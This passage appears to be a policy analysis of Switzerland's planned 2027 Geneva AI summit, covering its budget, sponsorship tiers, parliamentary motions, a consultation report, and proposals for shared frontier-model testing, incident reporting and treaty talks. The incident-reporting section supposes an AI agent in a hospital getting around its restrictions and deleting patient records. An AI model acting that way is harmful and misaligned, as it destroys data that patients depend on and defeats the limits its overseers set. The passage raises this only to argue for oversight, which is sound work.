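Switzerland then needed India's support, because the current host helps choose the next one and other countries were also interested. Swiss officials co-chaired preparatory work for the Indian summit and planned a joint event at the World Economic Forum in Davos. India had not yet given its answer in January 2026, when the Federal Council confirmed that Switzerland wanted to host and had secured the funding.

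### A meeting of ministers for CHF 5 million

The departments proposed inviting ministers instead of heads of state and government. They expected such a summit to cost about CHF 5 million, compared with about CHF 43 million for the British summit and €13 million, before security, for the French one. Geneva's conference centres and diplomatic missions can handle ministers without special arrangements, whereas hosting presidents would add several million francs for security and protocol. The departments conceded that leaders attract more attention, but thought this mattered less in Switzerland, which has no powerful president to host them.

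This choice limits what the summit can do about severe risks, though not as much as one might expect. A digital minister can approve a format for incident reports but would probably need a president's backing to open treaty talks that touch on national security. Seoul, which the departments class as a ministerial summit, still produced the companies' promises on intolerable risks. (Leaders did join one session there by video.)

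The draft budget from December 2025 shows where the money was to go:

| Item | CHF |
|---|---|
| Venue, logistics, security and event agency | 2,900,000 |
| High-level sessions, including catering | 600,000 |
| Communication and branding | 575,000 |
| Exhibition space and evening reception | 455,000 |
| Preparation | 355,000 |
| Reserve of 10% | 488,500 |
| **Total** | **5,373,500** |

The preparation budget includes CHF 130,000 for winning the bid and CHF 85,000 for meetings of about five working groups. It excludes officials' salaries, so it understates the work that goes into the content. But it covers only one in-person meeting per group, which is very little if governments disagree about a text. The sponsorship brochure says the groups should achieve concrete progress, such as declarations or agreements, before the summit. Anyone who wants a result on severe risks will therefore need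 a working group on the subject well before June.

### What sponsors can buy

DETEC offered CHF 2 million and the foreign ministry about CHF 1.4 million in staff time and services. Sponsors and other federal budgets had to cover the remaining CHF 2 million or so, and the departments warned that the summit would not take place in Switzerland if they didn't. By the time of their interim report, the departments had pledges of CHF 2.5 million from cantons, companies, foundations, universities and civil society institutions, including CHF 1.75 million in writing.

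A "gold" partner pays at least CHF 250,000 and gets a place on a panel in the official programme. A "silver" partner pays at least CHF 75,000 and can hold its own side event, which the organisers will promote. In August 2026 the Federal Council said that sponsorship would not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes.

A paid panel place doesn't strictly break that promise, because panellists don't write the final declaration. But ministers will hear from a company that has paid for its place, while a small safety group would need an invitation. The organisers could reduce the imbalance by reserving free places on the same panels for independent researchers. Groups without money can also announce their own events in the official "Road to Geneva" series, which BAKOM describes as open to researchers and civil society.

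### What is fixed and what is still open

The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre. In August 2026 the government raised the estimated cost to about CHF 6 million. It also chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The word "use" again emphasises those who deploy AI rather than those who train it.

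Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of CERN, is the Federal Council's delegate for the summit. Her tasks include mobilising prominent participants and providing "impetus for potential initiatives and outcomes". She could therefore propose work on severe risks, but DETEC leads the preparations and the Federal Council sets the objectives. OFCOM says the framework should stay open enough to take account of new developments. Under a draft decision in the government papers, DETEC would report on progress by the end of 2026 and propose next steps if necessary, which would give the government an opportunity to be more specific.

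The low budget was based on the summit taking place directly before or after the ITU's AI for Good summit, which, according to the papers, was scheduled for 21–25 June 2027. If the ITU keeps those dates, the two events will overlap. Many experts would already be in Geneva, but small delegations would again have to choose between meetings, as they did in July 2026.

### Minimal rules or a binding agreement?

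Swissinfo reported in July 2026 that Rösti wants international governance of AI to be "minimal". It also reported that he told the UN's Global Dialogue the same week that it must put people at the centre.

In September he said the summit's most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He also said that one country alone can't answer many of the open questions about regulating AI. Supporters of a treaty would agree, but they draw a different conclusion.

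Baptiste Hurni, a Social Democrat in the Council of States, answered Rösti within days. In *IA*, a column for the newspaper Blick, Hurni (2026) equated minimal regulation with maximum danger and said Switzerland had a decisive role to play. In the same month, Linda de Ventura filed the motion for talks on a binding agreement about severe risks. The agreement should be "as ambitious as possible", wording that would leave the government a lot of discretion.

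Inside IT reported on 13 November that the government opposes the motion but partly shares its concern. Neither chamber has voted on it. Judging by Rösti's statements, one objection may be that a binding agreement goes beyond the minimal governance he wants. As host, Switzerland also has a practical reason to avoid being required to push for a treaty. Governments that oppose one might send junior officials or stay away, and Switzerland would find it harder to present itself as a neutral bridge.

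Some politicians also distrust the warnings. In Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* (2026), a column on digital politics, the National Council member Franz Grüter asked whether AI companies warn about their own technology out of responsibility or also to slow down competitors. The question is fair because costly rules can protect large companies from small ones. But a company's motives don't show whether a danger is real, and independent tests would help to assess both.

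Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council, argues for stronger action in *Parldigi direkt* (Andrey, 2026). He points out that international rules already exist for nuclear energy, systemically important banks, and chemical and biological agents, while AI developers still largely test their own models. He adds that governments shouldn't wait for the next summit or the one after, because AI systems are becoming more powerful within weeks and months.

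Andrey and members from every parliamentary group have filed a separate motion, which he says calls for an ambitious summit with enough funding to support it. The motion is probably connected to the cross-party demand in October, reported by Schurter, that the summit centre on global AI risks. Andrey writes that the Federal Council hesitated at first but now recommends accepting the motion, though as a backer he has an interest in saying the government has changed its mind. Still, the two recommendations suggest that the government will accept a more ambitious approach to AI risks as long as parliament doesn't commit it to a binding treaty.

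The cross-party motion also has a better chance of passing before the summit. If nobody contests it, the National Council could adopt it this winter and the Council of States in the spring. The new parliamentary group on AI could help.

### What the consultation recommended

The foundation ICT4Peace ran a consultation with GenAI Zürich, which organises an AI conference, and the suggestions favoured outcomes other than a treaty. The consultation combined written submissions with a roundtable of 42 people on 1 April 2026. Thomas Schneider of OFCOM and the diplomat Markus Reubi moderated the roundtable with ICT4Peace's founder, Daniel Stauffacher, so the officials preparing the summit heard the suggestions directly.

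GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) recommends that the summit help countries put existing principles into practice, and explicitly not start "a universal treaty process". Participants were frustrated with summits that end in declarations. They wanted a few products that people could use afterwards, such as audit templates, model texts for transparency, pilot projects and courses on AI. The report proposes five areas of work:

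- trusted and open infrastructure, with Apertus as a leading Swiss contribution
- practical tools for governing AI
- AI literacy and adoption
- human rights and humanitarian law
- help for smaller and developing countries

None of the 15 recommendations deals specifically with loss of control or AI-assisted biological weapons. The closest one calls for work on "high-risk uses", a term that mainly covers military AI, surveillance and the protection of civilians. Some submissions did propose measures that would help with severe risks, including common formats for incident reports, benchmarks and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

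The report is not presented as a representative survey. The roundtable was by invitation, and 50 of the 55 respondents wanted to contribute to the summit, which gives some of them a reason to favour projects they could supply. The report is better evidence of what active Swiss organisations would help build than of what the public wants. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI was a common priority in the EPFL survey.

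The report distinguishes subjects on which willing countries can make progress by themselves from those, such as military AI, that depend on the major powers. Among measures against severe risks, incident reporting and testing belong mostly to the first group, while binding limits on frontier developers belong to the second because most of those developers are American or Chinese.

### A declaration with tasks and deadlines

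A declaration would be the easiest result to achieve, but it would also be easy to ignore. Countries already acknowledged catastrophic risks in the Bletchley declaration, so repeating this in Geneva would add little. Signatures from both the United States and China would be worth more, since they would show that the two still agree on the danger. But the United States might not sign, since it did not support even the non-binding text at the Paris summit.

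A more useful declaration would assign tasks. For example, each government could agree to name an office by the end of 2027 to receive urgent warnings about AI, and to publish its contact details. This would be a modest step, but outsiders could check whether each government had taken it.

### Shared testing of frontier models

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

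The Geneva summit could build on the Paris Call by persuading more countries and companies to join, starting with Google, which has thousands of employees in Zurich. It could also replace the Call's phrase "where appropriate" with a rule. For instance, signatories might agree that, before release, an outside team must test any model that scores above a set level on a hacking benchmark. A company could still leave the agreement, but it could no longer decide case by case that testing was inappropriate.

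Governments also need to know whether they can trust one another's tests. Two laboratories could run the same hacking test on the same model and compare their scores. If one concluded that the model was harmless and the other that it could break into a hospital network, they would have to find out why before anyone relied on either result. This exercise needs a willing developer and a few specialists. Governments could start it before the summit and present the results there.

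Switzerland has researchers who could take part, but no official testing body for frontier models. Andrey suggests giving the job to the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity (NTC), a Swiss organisation that tests digital products for security flaws. He compares the role to that of the Spiez Laboratory, which analyses chemical and biological agents and whose findings are respected internationally. The NTC would be well suited to testing whether models can hack, but it would need other experts to assess whether a model could deceive its testers or help someone make a pathogen.

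Germany could be an ally. At the UN in September, its foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, criticised companies' voluntary commitments and called for better testing before release and the reporting of security flaws, according to n-tv's *Wadephul warnt bei UN-Auftritt vor KI-Risiken* (2026).

### A common incident report

Incident reporting is probably the most achievable result that would improve safety. The Paris Call includes a promise of shared alerts, respondents to the Swiss consultation asked for a standard format, and Costa Rica made a similar suggestion at the Global Dialogue.

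If an AI agent in a French hospital got around its restrictions and deleted patient records, a standard report could record the model and version, what the agent was supposed to do, what it did, how staff noticed and whether they could stop it. A Swiss authority could then warn hospitals that use the same model. After several such reports, it could also tell whether the problem came from one hospital's poor software setup or from the model itself.

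Companies may hesitate to report incidents because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and a detailed report could show attackers what to exploit. Software companies partly reduce the risk of helping attackers by warning those affected first and publishing the technical details after fixing the flaw. That works less well for a model whose weights are public, because its developer can't make users install a safer version. Companies' fear of lawsuits and bad publicity is harder to address, and voluntary reporting would probably miss some of the worst cases. A scheme that collected only minor incidents could give false reassurance.

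### A start to treaty talks

The summit can give governments an occasion to announce talks, but it can't adopt a treaty or order anyone to negotiate one, since it has no members and no voting rules. Governments would need to agree on the subject, a chair, and the date and place of a first meeting. De Ventura's motion asks for a process of this kind, so one can support it without believing that governments could finish a treaty by June.

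*Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert* (Reich, 2026) reports that 22 heads of state and government called in September for tighter international oversight of the most capable AI, though critics warned of a sham solution. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, 2026). The Geneva summit falls about five months before that deadline, so it would be a convenient place to discuss a draft.

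A binding treaty would take much longer. The Council of Europe took more than four and a half years from setting up its first AI committee to adopting a text, and that text is still not in force. American participation is also unlikely for now, because President Trump rejected stricter regulation shortly before Wadephul's speech. Talks among willing countries could still settle definitions and inspection methods that others might accept later, perhaps after a serious accident. The proposed compact on extreme AI risks could be a starting point.

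Andrey wants Geneva to do for critical AI systems what Basel does for large banks. This could be an alternative to a treaty, because the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision doesn't make binding law. Supervisors from the main financial centres agree on standards, and each country then writes them into its own rules. This has worked fairly well because the committee includes the countries where the biggest banks are based. An AI committee would need American and Chinese officials for the same reason, but they might find it easier to join than a treaty.

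Switzerland could combine these options by inviting every government to adopt the incident format and letting those that want treaty talks announce them separately. A country that rejects a treaty would then have no reason to reject the rest.

Someone has to check whether governments do what they agree to at the summit. The promises companies made in Seoul were voluntary, no government could enforce them, and the companies set their own thresholds. The Swiss consultation recommended setting up a follow-up mechanism before the summit. Switzerland will also have some influence over who hosts the next summit, as India did, and could support a candidate that agrees to put progress on testing and incident reports on its agenda.
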